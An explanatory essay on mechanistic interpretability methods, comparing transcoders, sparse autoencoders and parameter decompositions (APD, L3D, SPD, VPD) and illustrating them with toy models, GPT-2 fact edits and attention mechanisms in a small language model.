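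The usual reply is to train on varied text, make the transcoder match every layer, not just the final output, and test the resulting circuits by intervention. A newer study, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), offers a more specific reply, although it supports the first view at least as much. It compared the latents of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the layers they imitate, treating each gated neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. A latent counted as a copy of a neuron if its read and write directions both matched the neuron's with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

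In late layers, these copies often accounted for about half or more of all latent activations. In Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share rose from 58% to 83%. The copies also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's match to how the original layer responds to small changes in its input. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the original layer's. The similarity was about the same using only the copies, and about 0.05 using only the other latents.

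So transcoders seem to be most faithful where they rediscover neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear map to correct their combined output. With this correction, the neurons preserved the model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Without it, they did worse on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. Because the correction is a learned approximation, this version of the first view no longer uses only what the network supplies.

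Transcoders do find things that neurons miss. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the passage that most activated the latent chosen for each phrase. The latent fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. A Jacobian covers only very small changes, so the other latents may still capture how the layer responds to larger ones, despite their low score.

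### The error that remains

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but perhaps only up to a point. For n latents with k active, Gao and colleagues fitted their GPT-4 results with a formula of the form

L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but B(k) does not depend on n. With their fitted constants, B is about 20% of the variance in the activations when k is 32, and about 18% when k is 128. They suggest that some of this could be unstructured noise.

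This limit is an extrapolation, and it can't hold literally for every dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary, with a latent for every possible direction, could reconstruct any activation with a single latent. That dictionary would explain nothing, which is a good reason not to judge dictionaries by reconstruction error alone.

In an attribution graph, the remaining error appears as nodes that affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling, to write a macro that searches for passwords. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. People often most want explanations for unusual inputs like this one, though the graph does show where it fails, and a partial explanation may still be useful.

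### Attention

Transcoders replace only the MLP layers. Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that attention goes to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt".

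The same gap makes some graphs nearly useless. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

Attention is harder for this view to explain because a head's score depends on two positions, so its natural parts are pairs of latents. If 100 latents are active at each position, a single score has 10,000 possible pairs. The original attribution graphs don't explain attention patterns. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method that explains these patterns through interactions between features and adds them to attribution graphs, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of the company's research feed.

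### Features that form curves and planes

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. For example, models tend to place the days of the week around a circle, so that Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. If the circle is centred on zero, four latents pointing along the positive and negative halves of two axes can reconstruct every point on it exactly, with at most two active at a time.

A strong sparsity penalty may favour a different solution, in which each latent covers a short arc and only one is active at a time. With ten evenly spaced latents, the worst error is sin²(18°), or about 10% of the squared length. With 100 it is about 0.1%. A larger dictionary reduces the error by cutting the circle into smaller pieces, even though four latents would have been enough, and no single piece shows that there is a circle.

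In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for manifolds, which here are curves, surfaces or similar shapes on which a concept's values lie. They found them for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours. The shapes also matter to the model's behaviour, since moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the output probabilities smoothly.

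They then trained five kinds of SAE on the layer. The latents overlapped, with many partly redundant ones active on each shape, a pattern the researchers call "dilution". Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, while others followed the decade. None of the SAEs used a compact set of latents for each shape, as the four-latent solution does, or divided the shapes into separate arcs.

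Curvature may also explain part of the error that remains in large dictionaries. A few active latents can span only a flat region, so they fit a curved shape imperfectly. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, examined 844 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In layers where the activations were more curved, adding latents reduced the error more slowly. In the 9-billion-parameter model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the differences between layers in how quickly the error fell.

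Curvature changes with depth, so something else that varies with depth could explain this correlation. But geometric measures predicted the results for held-out layers better than depth did. Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes. The SAEs reconstructed the flat shapes almost perfectly, and curvature was the best predictor of the error at the largest dictionary size. It is still an open question whether the error in real models would persist with an unlimited number of latents.

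Common curves could also take up most of a dictionary's latents. Each extra latent on a common curve reduces the error a little, possibly by more than a latent for a rare concept would. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that this can happen in theory, but they don't know whether it happens in real models. When their artificial features varied in strength as well as in position on the curve, the SAEs didn't keep dividing them into smaller pieces, and extra latents soon stopped helping.

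Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must still contain their geometry, even if it is spread over many latents. To regroup those latents, they fitted a statistical model of which ones fire together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each one fires. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they hadn't looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions worked poorly, because latents on different parts of a curve needn't point the same way. The researchers regard regrouping as a workaround, since latents that take part in several shapes blur the groups.

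## View three: the parts are vectors in the weights

Activations are the results of a network's computations, so a dictionary can describe them well without explaining how the network produced them. The third view is that the parts are in the weights. Training changes only the weights, so any mechanism a network learns must be there. Braun and colleagues conclude that a mechanism should be a vector in the space of all the weights, and they call such a vector a parameter component.

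A component has an entry for every weight in the network, so it can span several neurons, attention heads and layers. It can also handle a feature with several dimensions, such as a circle representing the days of the week, without splitting it into pieces. Attention layers consist of weight matrices too, so in principle the approach applies to them unchanged.

Another advantage is that the components have to add up to the original weights, which limits how finely one can split them. Suppose a layer rotates a plane. A transcoder fits the rotation better the more latents it has, as an SAE does with a circle. But if a thousand such rank-one pieces have to add up to the rotation matrix, each can be only about 1/500 of the size it would need to handle an input alone. Splitting the rotation therefore gains nothing, and it is better to keep it as one component.

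Braun and colleagues also use components to define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism for that combination.

These are good reasons to look in the weights, but they don't determine which components to look for, because there are infinitely many ways to write a list of numbers as a sum.

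### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

The first method for choosing among them was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues published in January 2025. It has three aims. The components should add up to the weights (faithfulness), each input should need few of them (minimality), and each should be as small a piece of machinery as possible (simplicity). This faithfulness is stricter than that of a circuit, which only has to reproduce the network's behaviour, because two networks can behave identically with quite different weights.

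APD starts with a fixed number of components, each as long as the network's full list of weights θ, and repeats these steps:

1. Add up all the components and compare the sum with θ.
2. Run the original network on an input x, and use gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output. This estimate is the component's attribution.
3. Add up only the components with the highest attributions, and run the network again with that sum, κ(x), as its weights.
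4. Compare the two outputs, and penalise the selected components for having a high rank.
5. Adjust all the components slightly to reduce the total loss.

The total is a weighted sum of three losses:

L_faithfulness = mean squared error between θ and Σ P_c

L_minimality = D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)))

L_simplicity = Σ over selected components, Σ over their singular values λ, of |λ|ᵖ

D is a measure of how much two outputs differ, such as the KL divergence. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also train the second run to match some of the original's hidden activations, because the components might otherwise learn to produce the same output in a different way.

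Attributions are needed because an exact test would require running the network with every combination of components removed. With 130 components, that is about 10³⁹ runs. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each weight. Multiplying it by a component, entry by entry, and adding up the results estimates how much the output would change without that component. This takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each number in the output.

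The gradient-based estimate of a component's effect can be badly wrong where the function has flattened out. Suppose the output is tanh(w), and a single component supplies the whole weight, w = 3. The gradient at w = 3 is about 0.01, so the estimated effect of removing the component is about 0.03, but removing it lowers the output from 0.995 to zero.

In step 3, APD keeps a fixed number of components per batch of inputs, not per input. If the batch has 100 inputs and the researchers allow an average of two components each, the method keeps the 200 highest attributions, so some inputs can use more components than others. The researchers have to choose the average in advance, and a poor choice can spread one mechanism over several components or force several into one.

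The simplicity loss adds up the singular values of the selected components, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices whose directions are at right angles to one another, and the singular values are the sizes of those pieces. Because p is less than 1, the loss is lower for one large piece than for several small ones with the same total size. With p = 0.5, a single singular value of 1 gives a loss of 1, while two values of 0.5 give about 1.41. However, the loss also falls whenever a selected component shrinks, so it can make components smaller than they should be.

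APD also needs a lot of memory, because each component takes as much memory as the whole network. In the worst case, the memory needed grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a model with 67 million parameters, that would mean storing about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ numbers.

### Five features in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues first tried APD on a toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, the network that squeezes five features into two dimensions. It computes

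x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a matrix with two rows and five columns. Each column is the arrow for one feature. If the arrows form a regular pentagon and have length one, W is as follows.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second row | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

The natural components are five matrices, each of which keeps one column of W and sets the other four to zero. They add up to W exactly, and each has rank one.

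One component is also enough for any input with a single active feature. Suppose only feature 2 is on, with a value of 1. Before the biases and ReLU, the full network produces 1 for feature 2 and the usual interference on the other four. Replacing W with only the second component eliminates that interference. If every bias is −0.31, the ReLU also removes it in the full network, so both versions output 0.69 for feature 2 and zero for everything else.

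Singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, can't produce this answer. It yields no more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is smaller, which here means at most two. For a regular pentagon, the two singular values are equal, so any pair of perpendicular directions works equally well. One valid choice is the two rows of the table. Each of those pieces mixes several features, and an input with only feature 2 needs both pieces.

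APD found the five columns. The average cosine similarity between each column of W and the best-matching component was 0.998, an angle of less than four degrees. But the matching columns were on average only 0.893 times as long as the columns of W. Since the components still added up to W, the missing length had to be in other components, and Braun and colleagues suspect that each contained small amounts of the others' mechanisms. In a larger version, with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the average cosine similarity was 0.996 and the average length ratio was 0.935.

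The smaller experiment was brittle. It worked only after the researchers took the attributions from the learned components instead of the original network, a change that didn't help elsewhere. They had also derived the "correct" answer from APD's three aims, so the test shows that training can find a division that meets those aims but can't show that the aims are right.

### One hundred functions in fifty neurons

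The pentagon stores features in superposition but hardly computes with them. For a harder test, Braun and colleagues used their network with 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1 and usually zero. For every input, the target was

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

The residual stream had 1,000 dimensions, and each input entered it along its own fixed, random direction. The stream itself carried xᵢ to the output, so the neurons only had to add the ReLU. The trained network did better than one that computes 50 functions and ignores the rest, and it seemed to spread every function over several neurons.

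Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components, because some tend to die during training. For each input, APD learned a component that used the same neurons as the original network did. The researchers then ablated random halves of the components. The output barely changed if they spared the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they didn't. Some components also partly computed a second function, so ablating them sometimes caused errors on an apparently unrelated input.

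Another experiment split the 50 neurons between two layers. APD again found components for the individual functions, and these components spanned both layers. This supports the claim that a weight vector can capture a mechanism spread over several layers. However, more of the components combined two functions than with a single layer.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which traced the network's advantage to mixing between inputs, undermines this test. The random input directions are not quite perpendicular, so the stream does not return x unchanged. If W_E is the matrix that places the inputs in the stream, the stream delivers W_EᵀW_E x. To reach the target, the neurons must therefore produce

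ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E

The diagonal of M is zero, and its other entries are typically about 0.03 in size. Each output thus includes small amounts of the other 99 inputs, and the neurons have to correct for this.

This extra job explains the good score. Ignoring one function gives an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, since the ReLU is zero half the time and x² averages 1/3 over the other half. Ignoring half of the functions therefore gives an average error of 0.0833 per function. According to the study's original post, the trained network reached about 0.06, and its advantage over 0.0833 grew almost in proportion to M when M was small. When the researchers removed the mixing and continued training, the error immediately rose to 0.0833 or more. The network's neurons also lay mostly along 50 of the 100 directions of M, so its weights seem to depend heavily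 on the mixing.

The objection is more to the test network than to APD, whose components did match the neurons the network used. But if the network isn't really computing 100 functions, then 100 components isn't clearly the right division, and the experiment is poor evidence that APD can separate computations in superposition.

Braun and colleagues had themselves doubted whether the network was a genuine case, which is why they chose the name "compressed computation". Three of them later wrote *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. In a forum discussion of that paper, after the criticism, someone replying on the researchers' side agreed that the network was "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped".

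There is now a better test case. Bushnaq, who worked on APD, suggested changing the loss, which led Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim to the fourth-power version of the task, where a network does seem to compute all 100 functions. They also worked out most of how it does so. Each input switches on a few neurons, which act as its "codeword", and the output weights identify the input from that codeword. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the network's largest output was the one for the second input in every case they tested. Given the codewords, three numbers were enough to build a network whose loss was only 13% higher than the trained network's. In July 2026, they were still planning to test APD and its successor on this network.

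### Rebuilding gradients

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, April 2025) introduces L3D, which splits up the gradients themselves, whereas APD uses gradients only to select components. If an input doesn't use a mechanism, small changes to that mechanism leave the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero in that mechanism's direction. The gradients for many different inputs should therefore be combinations of a few recurring directions.

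The pentagon model shows why this can work. The gradient for the matrix that multiplies the input x is an outer product of some vector with x. If only feature 2 is active, only the second entry of x is non-zero, so only the second column of the gradient is non-zero. Across many inputs, the gradients identify the same columns that APD looks for.

L3D works as follows:

1. For each input, pick another input at random and use its output as a reference.
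2. Calculate the gradient of the difference between the two outputs with respect to the weights.
3. Convert this gradient into one number for each learned direction, or "subnetwork".
4. Keep only the largest numbers, and use them to rebuild the gradient.
5. Adjust the directions to reduce the error, measured relative to the length of the gradient.

The method measures change against the random reference. Chrisman and colleagues considered using a uniform output or the average output instead, but these may look nothing like a real output. To save memory, they restrict the subnetworks to low rank.

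| Model | Subnetworks | Error in rebuilt gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | 5 | 19% |
| Linear combinations of 10 inputs, 5 hidden neurons | 10 | 6.4% |
| Squares of 5 inputs, 4 hidden layers | 5 | 32% |
| One attention block of a small story model | 100 | 40% |
| One block of a small image model | 100 | 23% |

In the three toy models, each subnetwork corresponded to a single input. Part of the 32% error was avoidable, because the researchers always kept 10% of the numbers, which averages only half a subnetwork per input when there are five subnetworks.

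In the story model, one subnetwork mattered most after "Thank", where the model predicts "you", and another after "Once upon". The researchers picked these as favourites from the 100 subnetworks, most of which they describe as interpretable. The 100 leave out 40% of the gradient, so the list is incomplete. Still, it is encouraging that L3D found interpretable parts in an attention layer, because attention layers are hard to explain with activation directions.

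L3D's directions don't have to add up to the weights, so they aren't a factorisation of the form θ = P₁ + … + Pₙ. Each one is a direction in which to move the weights to change a behaviour. In the pentagon model, moving the weights along one direction mainly affected the matching feature, and moving them far enough switched that feature off. But a gradient is reliable only for small changes, and Chrisman and colleagues doubt that the method would work for every circuit.

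### Random masks instead of attributions

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey stopped using gradients to judge which parts matter. Their method, SPD, still requires the parts to add up to the weights, but it changes what the parts are and how it tests them.

SPD divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Here v_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads, and u_c is the direction it writes. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can represent computation in superposition. Subcomponents are also far smaller than APD's components. In the network with 50 neurons, a full APD component has 100,000 numbers, as many as the two weight matrices combined, while a subcomponent has 1,050.

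A small neural network for each subcomponent then predicts its causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1. Its only input is the subcomponent's own reading, v_c·a, where a is the vector of activations that enters the matrix. SPD uses g to draw a random mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1

SPD multiplies each subcomponent by its mask, runs the network, and compares the output with the original. If g is 1, the mask is 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0.25, the mask can be anything from 0.25 to 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0, which removes the subcomponent, to 1. Over many training steps, SPD tries many combinations of partial ablations, which makes it hard for a subcomponent to look unimportant merely because others compensate for it.

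Predicting an importance of 1 for everything would satisfy this test, so a penalty pushes the predictions down. The full loss is

L = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_masked + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ Σ gᵖ

The second term compares the outputs when SPD masks all matrices at once. The third compares them when SPD masks one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last is the penalty, summed over all subcomponents, and it replaces APD's fixed number of active parts.

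A subcomponent resembles a transcoder latent, since each reads one direction and writes another. *Weights Read and Write Features* treats transcoders as a special case of parameter decomposition. But a transcoder latent counts as active when the value it reads exceeds a threshold, whereas a subcomponent counts as active when the network needs it, whatever value it reads.

SPD recovered the pentagon almost perfectly. Of its 20 subcomponents, five matched the columns of W and the other 15 shrank to nearly zero. The cosine similarity between the five and their columns was 1.000 and the length ratio was 0.993, compared with 0.998 and 0.893 for APD. SPD largely avoided APD's shrinkage of the matching components because it penalises a subcomponent's importance rather than its size. It also needed less tuning, and the result held across different random starts.

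Bushnaq and colleagues then tested the claim that components don't keep splitting endlessly. They inserted a 2×2 identity matrix into the middle of the pentagon model, where it passes the five features through. SPD found five subcomponents for W and only two for the identity matrix, while APD failed on this model.

The two identity pieces don't mean anything separately. Nearly every input needs both, so any other pair that adds up to the identity would work just as well, and the pair should count as one part. SPD leaves this grouping to a later step. Grouping was easy in toy models with known answers, but other networks need an automatic way to do it. Mechanisms that span several layers also need grouping, because each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix.

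### Is the output matrix one part or many?

SPD and APD decomposed the network with 50 neurons differently. Both divided the input matrix into 100 parts, one for each input feature. APD also divided the output matrix into roughly 100 parts. SPD divided it into 50 subcomponents, but they were active together on every input, so they amount to one part of rank 50.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD got this wrong because its researchers chose the number of active parts poorly. But SPD's result also depends on a setting. When they made the penalty β₃ too large, the output matrix split into about one subcomponent per input, much like APD's result. That setting also produced large errors in the masked runs, which is a reason to prefer the undivided matrix regardless of what anyone expected to find. The researchers had originally considered both results possible.

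A commenter in the discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* took the undivided matrix as a sign that something was wrong, because a network that runs many computations at once should have separate weights for writing each result. Someone replied that separate output weights would be very noisy, so a network does better to use the output matrix as one map for everything, and the method should then report one map. The person who replied had made the same mistake in earlier theoretical work until Linsefors pointed it out.

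The reply fits the definition of a part, since weights that are needed together for every input belong in one part. But the commenter also argued that the 100 parts of the input matrix were too easy to find. A hundred random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions are almost certainly independent, so rank-one pieces can separate them exactly. A single part of rank 50 explains little about the difficult step, which is how 50 neurons handle 100 inputs. The dispute is another reason to repeat the test on the network with known codewords.

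The versions with several layers gave similar results. SPD handled a network with 51 neurons in three layers and 102 functions, whereas APD had struggled with more than two layers. SPD was more stable than APD but still not fully reliable, because its results for these deeper networks varied with the random start.

### First tests on transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) extended SPD to transformers, which required changing how it predicts importance. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more to what follows, but a predictor that sees only one position at a time may be unable to tell the two apart. Christensen and Smith therefore gave the predictor a small attention layer so that it can take other tokens and their positions into account.

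Their first model had two attention layers, with one head each and no MLPs. It read a random sequence in which a special token appeared twice, once somewhere in the middle and once at the end, and it had to predict the token that followed the first appearance. Models solve this with an induction head, a circuit with two steps:

1. The token after the first special token attends to it and records that it comes next.
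2. The special token at the end attends to the token with that record and copies its identity.

SPD recovered both steps. An attention head has a query and a key matrix, which determine where it attends, and a value matrix, which determines what it copies. Each of these matrices needed only one subcomponent, except the value matrix in the second layer, which needed 11, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think it needed more because one direction is too few to tell 128 possible tokens apart.

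They also compared SPD with a greedy method that keeps only the largest SVD pieces of each matrix, and SPD needed fewer pieces to match the model's output. This is a more practical advantage than in the pentagon model, where SVD could not produce enough pieces. The largest SVD pieces account for most of the matrix, but a large piece may have little effect on the output for the inputs the model receives. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also uses exact SVD as a control, for a different method that it applies to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. This comparison separates the benefit of sparse connections from the benefit of splitting the matrices at all.

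In the induction result, the decomposed model closely matched the original's attention pattern in the second layer, with a KL divergence of 0.002, but not in the first, where it was 0.385. This may be harmless, since training used only the prediction at the last token, and most attention in the first layer doesn't affect it. But it shows that nearly perfect output didn't guarantee a match inside the model.

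Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2 Small, using two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most subcomponents are not needed, and training can combine them into a new circuit that gives the right answers. To discourage this, they also ran versions in which only some of the layers used the decomposed weights, so that no subcomponent could depend on the others being present.

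For the two sentences together, 96 subcomponents were active, a reported 99% reduction in size. This figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still works, spreading its attention evenly over the tokens.

In the first MLP layer, two subcomponents were active only for Bryant, one on "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and one on "Bryant". Another was active only on "Woods". The researchers removed these directions from the original weights:

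W′ = W − (uᵀWv) uvᵀ

where u and v have length one. This greatly reduced the probability of the right sport for the athlete in question and had little effect on the other. For Bryant, removing both directions worked best. After the edit for Woods, the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected only the step from athlete to sport.

These edits show that SPD can find narrow, effective places to intervene in a real language model, but they're weaker evidence that the first layer stores the facts. Christensen and Smith acknowledge earlier research showing that you can edit a fact in a place where the model doesn't store it. The edit may also have damaged the model's recognition of the name, which later layers need to look up the sport. Although the researchers checked the edits against 100 other facts, a decomposition based on two sentences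 can't show which parts GPT-2 reuses across ordinary text.

The 96 subcomponents may also be an incomplete list. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) warns that if several mechanisms promote the same answer and the softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) is saturated, the minimality loss will switch off as many of them as it can. In a toy model with deliberately redundant mechanisms, the decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents. Predicting Bryant's sport could easily be such a case, since both names seem to carry information about it.

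## Dividing the weights of a language model

In May 2026, six months after the two-sentence test on GPT-2 Small, Bushnaq and colleagues published a division of a whole small language model, based on billions of tokens of varied text. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the rank-one subcomponents, predicted causal importances and random masks of stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). It mainly adds a second set of masks, chosen to do as much damage as possible.

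Random masks turned out to be too weak a test. Suppose a method marks 100 subcomponents as unimportant on some input, but half of them each raise the score of the correct token by 1 and the other half each lower it by 1. With all 100 present, the effects cancel. Random masks between 0 and 1 typically shift the score by only about 3, but keeping the first half and removing the second shifts it by 50. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without worst-case masks, they could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

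### The training procedure

The target model has four layers, each with six attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes websites, scientific papers and code. Each layer has six weight matrices, four in attention (query, key, value and output) and two in the MLP. VPD divides these 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights. The rest are in the token embeddings, which VPD does not divide.

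VPD writes each matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. With Δ included, the parts always add up exactly to the original weights. The query and key matrices probably need it most, because each has 768 rows and columns but only 512 subcomponents, and 512 rank-one pieces can't add up to a matrix of higher rank than 512. The researchers fix the importance of Δ at zero, so the model has to work whether Δ is there or not.

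Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the target model on a batch of text, and record the activations that enter each of the 24 matrices.
2. Pass these activations to a second network, which predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token.
3. Mask the subcomponents as in SPD, with m = g + (1 − g)r and random values of r. Run the model with the masked weights, and measure the KL divergence from its original output.
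4. Do the same with another set of r values, which gradient ascent has adjusted to make the divergence as large as possible.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce the total loss.

In steps 3 and 4, the method masks a random selection of the matrices at each position, from one to all 24. SPD needed a separate run for each matrix to get this variety.

The importance network is much larger than SPD's tiny predictors. It is a single eight-layer transformer that predicts all the importances together and can use the tokens on both sides of the current one. Its dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the target model. So although each part is simple, the rule that selects the active parts is a large network that nobody has explained. Researchers can still check its predictions by ablation, because the target model runs without it.

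The search for damaging masks also needs a limit. In the packed networks that Bushnaq and Mendel designed, idle circuits add small errors that mostly cancel out. Masks tuned to a single input could keep only the errors that push in one direction, which would make idle circuits look important. To prevent this, the researchers carry the r values over from one batch to the next and adjust them only three times per step. This favors masks that do damage on many different texts over masks that rely on the noise in one.

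### Five losses

The total loss is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence under worst-case masks | 0.5 | Unimportant subcomponents must be removable even in the most harmful combination |
| KL divergence under random masks | 0.5 | They must also be removable in typical combinations |
| Sum of gᵖ | 0.0002 | Few subcomponents should be important at each token |
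| Frequency penalty | 0.0001 | No subcomponent should combine computations that it could leave to several rarer ones |
| Mean squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 | The subcomponents should account for nearly all of the weights |

As in SPD, the penalties on importance keep the method from marking everything as important. The random masks matter mainly early on, when training with worst-case masks alone tends to stall.

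The exponent p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 gets a penalty of only 0.01 when p = 2, but about 0.4 when p = 0.4. By the end, the penalty for a slightly important subcomponent is therefore not much smaller than for a fully important one. This pushes most values towards 0 or 1.

The final total of 24.6 is a poor measure of the decomposition's quality, because about 24 of it comes from Δ, even though a typical entry of Δ is only about 0.0015. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by its error under newly chosen worst-case masks and by L0, the number of subcomponents used per token.

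### A model in 9,972 pieces

The researchers gave the model 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, the 9,972 counted earlier were still alive at the end, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. An average of 205 are in use at each token, meaning that their importance is above zero, but the count differs considerably between layers, which the researchers number from 0.

| Layer | Alive | Active per token | Active share of those alive |
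|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

The 205 active subcomponents average fewer than nine per matrix, whereas each matrix can have a rank of up to 768. Even if all 205 were in the MLPs, where subcomponents are largest, they would contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, under 3% of the weights in the 24 matrices. This saving applies only to one token at a time. All the live subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, which may be more than the 28 million weights they describe.

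Layer 0 has the most subcomponents but uses each one rarely. This may be because its input is still close to the individual tokens, so many of its subcomponents respond to particular words. Layer 1 is harder to explain. It has fewer than half as many live subcomponents as any other layer, and those in its MLP interact unusually strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the decomposition of this layer is "somewhat pathological". They did most of their work on attention in layer 1, so those results may not be typical of what the method finds.

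### Attention as a sum over pairs

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one. Their dot product, apart from a constant scaling, is the attention score. The target model also rotates the vectors according to the distance between the two positions. If x is the current activation, y is an earlier one and R is the rotation for that distance, the score is

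(W_Q x) · R(W_K y)

Replacing each matrix with its subcomponents, u_c v_cᵀ for the query and s_d t_dᵀ for the key, and leaving out the small Δ terms, gives

score = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c · x)(u_c · R s_d)(t_d · y)

Each pair of subcomponents adds the product of three numbers to the score. The first is how strongly the query subcomponent reads the current activation. The second depends only on the weights and the distance. The third is how strongly the key subcomponent reads the earlier activation. If the three numbers are 2, 0.5 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score.

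Attention is more manageable with pairs of subcomponents than with pairs of activation latents. Layer 1 has only 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which form 720 pairs, and few of these pairs matter at any one position.

The formula also shows how one computation can involve several heads. The model stacks the queries of all six heads into one list of 768 numbers, 128 for each head. A query subcomponent reads one direction but writes to the whole list, so it can affect every head. For a given pair of subcomponents, only the middle number in the formula differs between heads. Every query and key subcomponent in layer 1 spanned more than one head.

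### One pair that directs attention to recent tokens

Many language models have a "previous token head", which attends mostly to the token just before the current one. In the target model this is head 1 of layer 1, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Other heads in the layer do this less strongly.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, which have the largest weights of any query and key subcomponents in the layer. In most heads, their joint contribution to the score is high at short distances and low or negative at long ones. Because both subcomponents are almost always in use, the contribution depends mainly on distance and hardly on which words are present.

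Ablation supported this account. When the researchers removed query subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on average attention. On individual prompts, subtracting only the pair's contribution from the attention scores also eliminated attention to recent tokens. A list of important heads would not have shown that they all shared a single mechanism.

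It is less clear why the model uses several heads for this. Each head may carry a different part of the previous token's information, since a single head can read only 128 of the 768 dimensions in the residual stream. The researchers compared the directions that the heads read. In some cases these overlapped slightly less than those of random matrices, which is only weak evidence for this explanation.

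The two subcomponents are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so they belong to the parts of the model that are nearly always in use. VPD can find such parts, but sparsity does little to help it divide them. Query subcomponent 316, for example, has a second role, in which it pairs with key subcomponent 119. That key subcomponent is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and the pair directs attention to boundaries in the text, often further back. Splitting the query subcomponent into one piece for each role would raise the penalties, because both pieces would be important nearly everywhere. The losses are therefore lower when the two roles stay together, whether or not they are separate mechanisms.

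### When a strong reading doesn't matter

Other pairs fit the sparse picture better. Query subcomponent 308 responds strongly to forms of "to be" and related verbs, such as "seems" and "remains", but it is usually important only when a word like "it" or "there" comes earlier, as in "there is a problem". In "he was excited", it responds to the verb just as strongly, but removing the subcomponent makes no difference.

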